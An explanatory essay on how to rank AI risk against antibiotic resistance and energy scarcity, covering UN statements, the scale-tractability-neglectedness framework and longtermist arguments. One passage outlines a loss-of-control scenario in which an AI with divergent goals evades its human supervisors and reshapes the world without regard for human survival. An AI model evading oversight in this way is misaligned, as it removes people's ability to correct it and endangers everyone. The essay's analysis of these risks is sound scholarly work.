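# Ranking long-term risks by urgency: AI, antibiotic resistance and energy scarcity compared

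## The question and the three problems

Ranking global risks means deciding which large threats to human life and welfare should get money, talent and political attention first. Governments do this when they write budgets, foundations when they choose what to fund, and scientists when they choose what to study. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition to these rankings, and people disagree sharply about where it belongs. Some think it should come first because a system that nobody can control might end human civilisation. Others think it is useful software that draws attention away from problems that already kill people or keep them poor, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria and shortages of affordable energy.

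In September 2026, six days before world leaders gathered in New York, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters of "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. According to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), he gave nearly half his remarks to AI, and he also credited it with "enormous potential" in health, education and climate. He repeated the list to the General Assembly on 22 September, where, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), he urged rival AI powers to manage "shared existential risks" together, as the Cold War rivals had done.

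Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took a very different view that same month. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (2026), quote him comparing an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions with a virus that does the same: "it is no contest. The worry is the virus." His comparison concerns disasters that kill millions, so someone could accept it and still think AI more likely than any virus to kill everyone. He and Guterres may therefore disagree less than they seem to. The remark also does little to support treating antibiotic resistance as urgent, since antibiotics do not work on viruses.

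The best-known attempt to place AI among other dangers is a single sentence from May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, persuaded Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign it. The signatories called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence groups AI with these risks but does not rank them. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on scale with nuclear war", a claim that the signed sentence does not contain.

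The sentence is also easy to agree with. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the same wording to the audience of a Harvard book talk where Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%. That audience had chosen to attend. A 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters found 70% in agreement with the same words, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found about 40%. Nobody in these groups had to say what should get less priority, so a person could call AI, pandemics, nuclear war and resistant infections global priorities without ranking them.

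Some people see AI as one useful tool among many and think that problems such as resistant infections and energy shortage should set the agenda. Their case is stronger than AI enthusiasts, or people frightened of AI, tend to acknowledge. A tool's value depends on the problem it helps solve, so planning should start from the problem. Resistant bacteria already kill patients, by a mechanism that microbiologists understand, and people without affordable power already go without refrigeration and decent lighting. Human extinction through AI has no precedent, and estimates of its likelihood rest on argument and judgement.

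James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones", and gave the example of people who think flying is dangerous compared with driving. Infection and fuel shortages are familiar risks, while AI is a new one. Some researchers add that the fear of AI took shape before there was evidence for it. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, complained that the whole discussion is framed in a way that predates deep learning (the neural-network methods behind current AI) and hasn't changed since. These are reasons to check one's reactions, but they don't settle how dangerous AI is, because an unfamiliar danger can still be real and a belief formed early can still be true.

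Guterres disputed the "only a tool" description at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, where he called AI systems "no longer tools awaiting instruction", according to Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper. It is not clear how much this distinction matters, because deciding whether AI is a tool does not settle how dangerous it is or which risk should come first. An obedient tool can do enormous harm in the wrong hands, and one near-term fear is that AI could help unskilled people make a dangerous virus. By contrast, a system that acts on its own plans might be too incompetent to threaten anyone.

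### Three questions inside the dispute

People who argue about "AI first" are often answering different questions.

The protection question is which danger deserves the most protective effort. The answer depends on how bad a disaster would be, how likely it is and whom it would affect. Guterres's list, the 2023 statement and Etzioni's virus all concern this question.

The development question is which technology people should develop first. An investor who says "AI first" means building AI faster, while someone who thinks AI is the worst danger may mean building it more slowly, or working out how to control it before making it more powerful. A person can consistently want rapid progress on a program that screens molecules for new antibiotics and a halt to general systems that could outwit their operators. The case for AI as a tool in medicine and energy mostly answers the development question,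 so someone can accept it without taking a position on protection.

The allocation question is which problem should get the next unit of money or attention. The answer depends on the size of the problem, how much others already spend on it, and how much difference a little more would make (a standard formula multiplies the three together). For example, an asteroid impact like the one 66 million years ago might well finish humanity. But astronomers have already identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of at least that size in the coming century. Another telescope may therefore add very little safety.

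Timing complicates this, because some work loses its value if postponed. At the briefing where he named his three existential threats, Guterres also said that in the Middle East de-escalation "must be priority one, priority two and priority three". He was talking about one region, not ranking the world's problems, but the remark fairly illustrates how leaders may not deal first with the threat they consider gravest in the long run.

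Who is deciding also matters. A government owes protection to its current citizens, holds powers that no donor can buy, such as legislation and treaties, and has to cover many dangers at once. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, for example, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from across the government, including the military and the Geological Survey, and to report to Congress every ten years. Its examples of such threats include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies.

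A donor has much more freedom. Her money is a small part of the total, so she can put all of it into one neglected problem and rely on others to look after the rest. A researcher's skills do not transfer easily. A microbiologist who has studied resistant bacteria for twenty years might conclude that AI is the greater danger and still do more good by staying in his field.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) distinguishes two ways to evaluate a risk. The first uses the preferences of a particular decision-maker, which suits an adviser whose duty is to that person. The second uses the value that the possible outcomes ethically deserve, which Bostrom considers more relevant to what the priorities of a society or an individual ought to be. Even people who agree entirely on the ethics can be right to do different things, because they control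 different resources.

### The three problems in outline

*Artificial intelligence* covers computer systems that do work people use intelligence for, such as writing, programming and planning. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review describes several ways it could lead to catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars, or it could speed up hazardous fields such as biotechnology until nobody could govern them. The route most directly linked to extinction is loss of control over artificial general intelligence, here meaning an autonomous system that reasons and plans better than humans. If such a system's goals differed from those of its makers, human supervision would hinder it from achieving them. The system might evade its supervisors and then alter the environment on a vast scale, without regard for human survival. Many leading researchers think this highly unlikely. The same technology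 may also help doctors find new drugs and engineers run power grids, though these benefits would not remove the danger or depend on it.

*Antibiotic resistance* is the ability of bacteria to survive drugs that used to kill them. It develops by natural selection. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria in a patient or farm animal, the few with a protective trait survive and multiply, and some of them pass the genes for it to other bacteria. Heavy use of antibiotics in medicine and farming speeds this up. Doctors also depend on antibiotics to make other treatment safe. In KBC's *WHO warns of gaps in global flight against antimicrobial resistance* (2026), Tedros Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), warns that surgery, childbirth and cancer care become riskier as the drugs fail. His colleague Jean-Pierre Nyemazi says in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting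 modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) that Covid-19 was very visible, whereas resistant infections have killed people unnoticed for years. This fits Hammitt's remark about familiar risks. The WHO usually speaks of *antimicrobial* resistance, a wider term that also covers fungi, viruses and parasites.

*Energy scarcity* means too little affordable energy, and the term covers situations that need quite different remedies. Energy poverty is a lasting condition in which households cook over wood or dung and lack dependable electricity. A supply shock is sudden, as when a war closes a shipping lane and fuel prices jump in countries outside the fighting. The Strait of Hormuz, where Guterres demanded respect for navigational rights in September 2026, is a main route for oil and gas tankers. Long-run depletion happens when people use up fuels faster than they find substitutes. AI adds to the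 demand for energy, and in ETV Bharat's *'We May Be The Last Generation Able To Set The Terms'* (2026), Guterres warns that the data centres behind it already use more electricity than most nations.

### Words for large harms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise achieve. The concept is Bostrom's, and he includes three classes besides extinction: humanity might stagnate permanently, develop fully but in an irreparably bad form, or reach a good position and then ruin it. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends, which would count even if everybody went on living. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* explains why the term cannot simply mean extinction. Humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only because the universe will run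 down, so the catastrophe is dying out early. The U.S. Code nevertheless limits existential risk to human extinction, which excludes a permanent tyranny.

A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions two proposed thresholds: ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and, from the Global Challenges Foundation, the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the lower threshold but not the higher one, which is the one that matters for the forecasts compared here. A nuclear war between Russia and the United States would meet both if the estimate he cites of more than five billion deaths is right, though other modellers expect less smoke and a milder outcome. Such thresholds suit single events, whereas antibiotic resistance kills steadily and could take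 a great many lives without ever crossing one.

A *risk factor* raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without causing one directly. Resource depletion is a plausible example. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it implausible that depletion would lead directly to extinction, but thinks it could leave civilisation considerably less resilient. The concept lets us include problems like energy scarcity in long-term rankings. It is also easy to abuse, because almost any misfortune makes the world a little more fragile. Anyone who ranks a problem as a risk factor therefore has to show how much more fragile it makes the world.

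For more ordinary harms, health economists use the *disability-adjusted life-year* (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. If a woman who could have expected to live to 80 dies of an untreatable infection at 40, her death counts as 40 DALYs. If a man spends five years with a condition that reduces his health by a fifth, that counts as one. A health ministry can use DALYs to compare the benefits of a vaccine with those of a cleaner stove. But there is no settled way to use them to count people who would never be born after an extinction, and much of the disagreement about AI stems from how to count those people.

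Outside this literature, "existential" often means only "very serious", partly because speakers change whose existence is at stake without saying so. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News about Guterres's three threats, uses the term for risks that could permanently halt humanity's progress. A few paragraphs later he says small island states face existential risks from rising seas. That is true of the islands, but it is a different claim. He defends including inequality among the three threats largely by arguing that it multiplies the other two, which would make it a risk factor. Policy writing also blurs the terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* introduces pandemics and climate change as global catastrophic risks and in the next sentence calls them existential threats, a stronger term that helps draw attention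 to a problem.

The technical sense can sound heartless. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this scheme excludes genocide from existential risk by definition. The objection is fair against anyone who uses the category to measure how much something matters, but Bostrom says explicitly that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or unimportant.

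He does use the category to rank risks, however. He argues in the 2012 paper that existential risks are more serious than any others of equal probability. In practice, the probabilities differ. Deaths from resistant infections are certain to continue, while the chance that AI destroys humanity's future is disputed. A government or donor cannot work out from the label "existential" how to weigh a certain harm against a possible and far larger one.

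## Estimating what extra effort achieves

A donor choosing between two problems won't solve either alone, so she needs to know how much good her money would add to what others already spend. Economists call this the *marginal* value of money, and it can differ widely from the average value of all spending so far. For example, a charity with plenty of cash will do its most important work whether or not she gives, so her gift pays for less important work. The framework of scale, tractability and neglectedness is a way to estimate marginal value across a whole problem, even when there are no measured results.

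### From three questions to a formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the first version of the framework around 2013 at GiveWell, a US organisation that recommends charities. GiveWell had looked first for good charities and then for good projects, but found it could judge neither without knowing the field around them, including what other funders would and would not support. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) therefore chose to study whole "causes", asking what the problem is, what people could do about it, and who else is working on it. It wanted causes where philanthropic funding was low relative to their importance and tractability. A first look at a cause took about twenty hours, so the framework began as a quick way to sort a long list. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose staff write in the Stanford Social Innovation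 Review that they have used the same criteria from the start.

Karnofsky's version had no numbers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied some in December 2014 while working on a different question, which was how much an extra dollar is worth when nobody knows how hard a research problem is. Somebody usually solves a solvable problem eventually, so he counted the dollar's benefit as the chance of getting the solution a year sooner. For the simplest case his answer was kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution this year rather than next, z is total spending so far, and k measures how promising the problem is. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability.

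Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce GiveWell's criteria, and he took the match as some evidence that they are robust. The evidence is fairly weak because 1/z comes from his assumption that each further dollar adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The match gives no support to the criteria for anyone who doubts that assumption about a particular problem.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published a similar scoring system in 2016. The following year, it replaced the system's qualitative score for tractability with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve, and credited Cotton-Barratt with helping on the revision.

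### How the units cancel

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each term is a ratio:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying them gives:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase) × (proportional increase ÷ extra dollars) = good done ÷ extra dollars

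The share of the problem solved is the denominator in scale and the numerator in tractability, so it cancels. The proportional increase in resources cancels in the same way, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The calculation works equally well with years of labour instead of dollars.

The neglectedness ratio is higher when existing effort is smaller, because a given sum then increases the budget by a larger proportion. An extra $1m raises a $10m budget by 10% but doubles a $1m budget. When the problem is a risk, the share solved is the proportional reduction in its probability. For example, cutting a 2% chance of catastrophe to 1.9% solves 5% of the problem.

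To illustrate how the terms interact, suppose problem A is ten times as large as problem B but receives twenty times as much money.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Current spending per year | $10m | $0.5m |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 5% | 10% |
| Good done by an extra $1m | 6.9 units | 15.8 units |

The last row requires an assumption about returns between doublings, because an extra $1m is far less than a doubling of spending for A and more than a doubling for B. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling solves the same share of the problem. The share solved is the tractability figure multiplied by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of new to old total spending.

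For A, an extra $1m raises spending from $10m to $11m. The base-2 logarithm of 1.1 is 0.1375, so the money solves 5% × 0.1375, or about 0.69%, of a problem worth 1,000 units, which is 6.9 units. For B, an extra $1m raises spending from $0.5m to $1.5m. The base-2 logarithm of 3 is 1.585, so the money solves 10% × 1.585, or about 15.8%, of a problem worth 100 units, which is 15.8 units. The extra $1m therefore achieves about 2.3 times as much on B, although B is the smaller problem.

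That win depends on how much money there is to give. The first dollar does four times as much good in B as in A, but B's advantage shrinks as its budget grows. Once B receives $2m a year, the next dollar does as much good in either. A funder with $10m to add would do best to put about $7.1m into A and $2.9m into B. A small donor could therefore give mostly to B and a finance ministry mostly to A, even if they agreed on all the figures.

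B's lead also depends on a guess about how much extra effort would achieve. If doubling the effort on B solved 4% of it instead of 10%, the extra $1m would yield 6.3 units and A would rank higher. 80,000 Hours allows for such uncertainty by requiring large margins. It scores each term on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores. A gap of four points, a hundredfold difference, gives it reasonable confidence that one problem is the better one to work on, and it treats a gap of three or less as closer to a toss-up. B leads A by less than one point, whereas a person's suitability for the work can add as many as four.

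### Why extra money usually buys less

The argument for logarithmic returns is that cheaper questions tend to be answered first, so later answers cost more. For example, a field might have ten open questions that cost $1m each to answer, ten that cost $10m and ten that cost $100m, with the expensive answers no more useful than the cheap ones. Researchers who start with the cheapest would spend $10m on the first ten answers, $100m on the next ten and $1bn on the last ten. Each batch would bring roughly the same benefit but cost ten times as much as the one before. Cotton-Barratt shows that roughly this pattern holds whether researchers choose their questions perfectly or work on all of them at once in complete ignorance, provided that the questions differ enormously in difficulty and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

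There is some evidence that real fields behave this way. Cotton-Barratt notes that US regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while the resources going into drug development grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. He adds that running out of easy discoveries may not fully explain this. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher noticed the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt calls the pattern a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one. He expects returns to be better than the rule predicts near the start of a field's life and worse near the end.

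If the rule holds exactly, the hundredth person to join a problem contributes a hundred times as much as the ten-thousandth. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grant-making as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with a gentler curve. On that curve, doubling the budget lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23% instead of 50%. With this curve fitted to the same doublings, an extra $1m yields 5.7 units in problem A and 18.2 in problem B, so B's lead is larger than on the logarithmic curve.

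### Where the method breaks

The problem is worse when returns rise before they fall. If work on B cannot begin without a $2m laboratory, $1m alone achieves nothing there, while in A it still yields 6.9 units. New fields often have this problem in a milder form. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, an introductory essay, points out that a very neglected cause may have no organisation to give money to and may first need someone able to found one. The essay also attributes a political disagreement to rising returns. The socialist writer Nathan Robinson complained that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, has little to say about mass participation. For someone who wants to shift political power, a movement is more worth joining if it is large, but the neglectedness term gives large movements a lower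 score.

80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems, and that within a problem they probably occur only at very small scales, if at all. That seems reasonable for research, but less so for legislation, where a campaign just short of a majority may get nothing. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, the philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with the more general concept of "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of more work. Leverage can account for constant or increasing returns, but somebody has to find out which applies, and a budget figure alone isn't enough to tell.

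Some problems, such as developing a vaccine, bring no benefit until they are completely solved. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt models such a problem as having a threshold, the amount of work needed to solve it. If the threshold is unknown and could plausibly be $10m, $100m or $1bn, each doubling of effort adds a similar amount to the chance of having passed it. The *expected* benefit therefore rises smoothly, even though the actual benefit comes all at once, and the formula still applies. 80,000 Hours accordingly gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction in it, though it concedes that a cautious person may not value the two equally. The approach fails if the threshold is known. For example, if a factory is known to cost $50m, the first $1m is useful only if others will pay the rest.

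An area may also be neglected because nothing in it works, as with perpetual-motion machines. Ageing is less clear-cut. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to it and finds very few institutes that study how to prevent its causes, but one reason is that many scientists think the work is extremely difficult. A small budget is therefore encouraging only when others have bad reasons for staying away, for instance because the people who would benefit have no votes and no money. The formula already allows for hopeless problems, since if doubling the effort solves 0% of a problem, the product is zero however small the budget. In practice, though, an analyst can look up the budget but has to guess the tractability, and an optimistic guess combined with a tiny budget produces a very high score.

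A budget of zero produces an absurd result, because any added sum is then an infinite proportional increase. A poor person whom no charity has reached would count as an infinitely neglected cause, although helping her costs no less than helping her neighbour. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1m unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst defines the problem. Malaria looks better than "global health" because the wider category includes diseases that are more expensive to treat. Estimates become misleading when the analyst compares the value of solving a whole problem with spending on one part of it. AI risk would look very neglected if an analyst counted every harm that AI might do but only the salaries of researchers who study loss of control. The same would happen with energy scarcity if an analyst compared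 all the harm of poverty with the budget of a single stove programme. Dividing a problem into ten equal parts doesn't cause this error, because each part would have a tenth of the value and a tenth of the budget, and the next dollar would do as much good as before.

### Whether anyone needs all three terms

A more basic objection is that the formula is circular. Someone who knows that another $10m would solve 5% of problem A, and that 5% of A is worth 50 units, already knows that $10m buys 50 units, without considering neglectedness. The framework is supposed to help people who lack this information, but they need it to fill in the formula.

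Some critics would therefore drop neglectedness as a separate factor. *Against neglectedness* (2017) argues that effective altruists give it great weight with little justification. A contributor to EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page calls the concept a "disaster", deliberately exaggerating, and argues that it is only a clue to tractability. A crowded field suggests that the best opportunities have been taken, but someone who can examine the remaining opportunities directly does not need this clue.

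Defenders accept the algebra but reply that people estimate some quantities better than others. Hardly anyone could say what $1,000 would achieve in research on keeping AI under control. An expert might be able to estimate roughly what doubling the number of researchers would achieve and, separately, how much a full solution would be worth. It is also easier to check whether each of these estimates is plausible than to check the final estimate that combines them.

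Cotton-Barratt's model provides another, seemingly stronger defence. It defines tractability as roughly the chance that a given amount of work will solve the problem, divided by the natural logarithm of how many times larger that amount is than present effort. Because of the logarithm, even a big mistake about difficulty has a limited effect on the estimate. His example is nuclear fusion, with annual spending of $5bn, an annual benefit of $1,000bn and an even chance of success by the time people have spent a hundred times as much as today. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each dollar brings an expected 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22. If success takes a thousand times as much instead, the return falls only to about $14. Scale and spending are easier to estimate than difficulty, and they can vary between problems by factors of thousands, so in this model they determine most comparisons.

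Cotton-Barratt notes that this protection disappears when a solution may be impossible or when nobody could reach it soon, and gives the example of sending people to other stars. People disagree about whether research can make very capable AI safe, and whether it can do so soon, so his argument can't be used to avoid that dispute.

The main alternative is to estimate the cost of specific interventions without considering the size of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* reports that GiveWell has found charities able to save a child's life for about $3,000, while health agencies in rich countries will spend over $1m to save one. A donor who wants to save lives can conclude from those two prices that the money should go abroad, without knowing how many children die each year or what the world spends on them, and without assuming that returns diminish.

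Costing is clearly better where good data exist and the outcomes are comparable. It works for malaria nets because researchers have counted the children who survived. It works badly for political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, and for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. A comparison between AI, resistant infections and energy scarcity includes some work that can be costed well and some that can't, and a method that scored only what trials have measured would leave out most of the work on AI risk. GiveWell originally planned to spend twenty hours on each of many causes, then about three months on each of the few that looked best, which suggests a sensible way to divide the work. The three terms suit the twenty-hour stage, but someone about to commit a career or $100m should want to know what it will achieve.

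### Where urgency enters

The formula has no separate term for urgency, and users of the EA Forum asked in 2023 and again in 2024 whether it should have one. It leaves urgency out because the product is already the value of effort made now. Urgency is the loss from acting later, so comparing the product for this year with the product for a later year shows how urgent a problem is. Adding urgency as a fourth factor would count the loss from delay twice.

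Delay can change any of the three terms. It can lower tractability if a method that works today stops working, or neglectedness if many others start working on the problem, since the same sum then makes a smaller proportional difference. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for such future effort and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. This matters most for a problem that is attracting money quickly, because a budget figure from two years ago may exaggerate how neglected it is.

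The two versions of the framework define scale differently. 80,000 Hours counts all the good that comes from solving a problem, whenever it comes. Cotton-Barratt's B is only the good of having the solution a year sooner. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and somebody will cure it eventually, bringing the cure forward by a year saves 100,000 lives, not everyone the disease would ever have killed. If the problem is a catastrophe that may strike before the solution arrives, a year's delay could mean losing everything the catastrophe destroys. An analyst who uses the total value of a solution for one problem and the value of having it a year sooner for another will get a meaningless ranking.

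Waiting also has benefits, since unspent money earns interest. In Cotton-Barratt's simplest case, a sole funder should keep paying for research as long as kB/z exceeds the interest rate. With interest at 3% and k at 1/15, the funder should stop when total spending reaches about twice the yearly benefit of a solution. For existential risks, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) favours earlier work, and work on risks that might arrive early, all else being equal.

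## How much future people should count

Suppose a health ministry can fund only one of two programmes. One would save 10,000 people from resistant infections, and the other would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. If the ministry counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the extinction programme saves 800 lives on average, far fewer than the infection programme. If it also counts 100 trillion people who might live later, the extinction programme saves the equivalent of 10 million lives, a thousand times as many as the infection programme. The evidence about both risks is the same in each case, so a view about people not yet born can settle the ranking.

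### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. They are right if only deaths matter. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the total war would kill only 80 million more. But Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction would prevent nearly all of human history.

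Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret that the highest achievements never came. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, thinks Parfit cared mainly about unfinished moral philosophy and would extend the concern to everything humans create and discover. This second reason makes extinction worse than a count of deaths suggests, but unlike the utilitarian reason, it gives no number to multiply by a small probability. Most of the later argument builds on the utilitarian reason.

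### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians should try to maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space, and Toby Ord brought the case for reducing existential risk to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020). In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill defend the bolder claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. The simplest form of their argument has six premises.

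1. A person's welfare counts equally whenever she lives.
2. The future could contain an enormous number of people. The authors' most cautious figure is 100 trillion, from 10 billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious computer programs.
3. It is good that people with good lives exist, and future lives will on average be good.
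4. A few events have effects that never fade. Extinction is one, and permanent rule by a machine or a dictator might be another.
5. People can change the chance of such events now.
6. The best action is the one with the highest expected value, meaning the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities.

For the fifth premise, the authors assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1bn of well-chosen work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. This would lower the risk by one in 100,000. With 100 trillion people to come, that would save a billion lives in expectation. The same $1bn spent on malaria nets, at about $4,000 per life saved, would save 250,000 lives, which is 1/4,000 as many.

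On the cautious population figure, some kinds of risk reduction save fewer lives per dollar than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 would save 0.025 lives if spent on nets, 0.02 if spent on pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids. On that figure, the case for further spending on risk reduction therefore rests on AI, where they admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. $1bn of AI work would match the nets if it lowered the risk by only one in 400 million. They think any reasonable estimate of the reduction is at least that large, but concede that others dispute this.

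### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the ethical premises but questions how large the future will be. Many longtermists think existential risk is high (Ord puts it at one in six by 2100), and a civilisation that faces such odds every century will not last long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works this out with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction.

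Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future, *E*, is therefore:

*E* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

After surviving this century, humanity has gained *v* and faces the same prospects again, so *E* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *E*). Solving for *E* gives:

*E* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

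At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *E* for the rest, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The programme's value is the product:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but less future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth one century. If the programme instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%.

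Greaves and MacAskill's calculation depends heavily on the risk per century. For humanity to last an expected 10,000 centuries, that risk has to be about 0.01%. If it is 20%, spending $1bn to lower this century's risk by one in 100,000 is worth about 500,000 lives instead of a billion. That is still twice what malaria nets achieve for the same money, but a slight overestimate of how much the spending reduces the risk could easily erase the advantage. Such an error would be much less likely to erase a 4,000-fold advantage.

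More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Thorstad lets the value of a century grow with the square of the time elapsed, so the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of this century. If value did not grow, but a programme could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever, the programme would be worth five ninths of the value of this century.

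### A time of perils

Cutting this century's risk could still have astronomical value if risk later falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation which acquires powerful technology passes through a "time of perils" and becomes safe if it survives. If the perils last *N* centuries, counting this one, and a safe future is worth *V*, then nearly all the value of cutting this century's risk is *fr* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*. This is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, times the value of what follows.

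The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the perils.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The perilous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left. With two perilous centuries and a 0.1% risk afterwards, the $1bn of AI work is worth about 80 million lives, 320 times as much as the nets. If the perilous period lasts only this century, the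 value is proportional to *r*, so a higher risk makes prevention more valuable, as most people would expect.

Longtermists have several reasons for expecting risk to fall. Risk cannot have been a constant 20% per century in the past, because humanity would have had about one chance in five billion of surviving even 100 centuries, and it has survived some 2,000. Ord's estimate also covers only the period to 2100. These points show that risk changes, but technology may keep raising it. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance more patient and united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain over 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as they do. He argues that this is far too little to produce the required fall.

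Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model, danger comes from consumption, whereas the main worries are technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The result also depends on societies spending optimally on safety, which they do not. Space settlement would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 this century, and a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars.

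Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for ranking AI. Bostrom and others have suggested that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Making AI safe would then secure a very long future. But that authority could be a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

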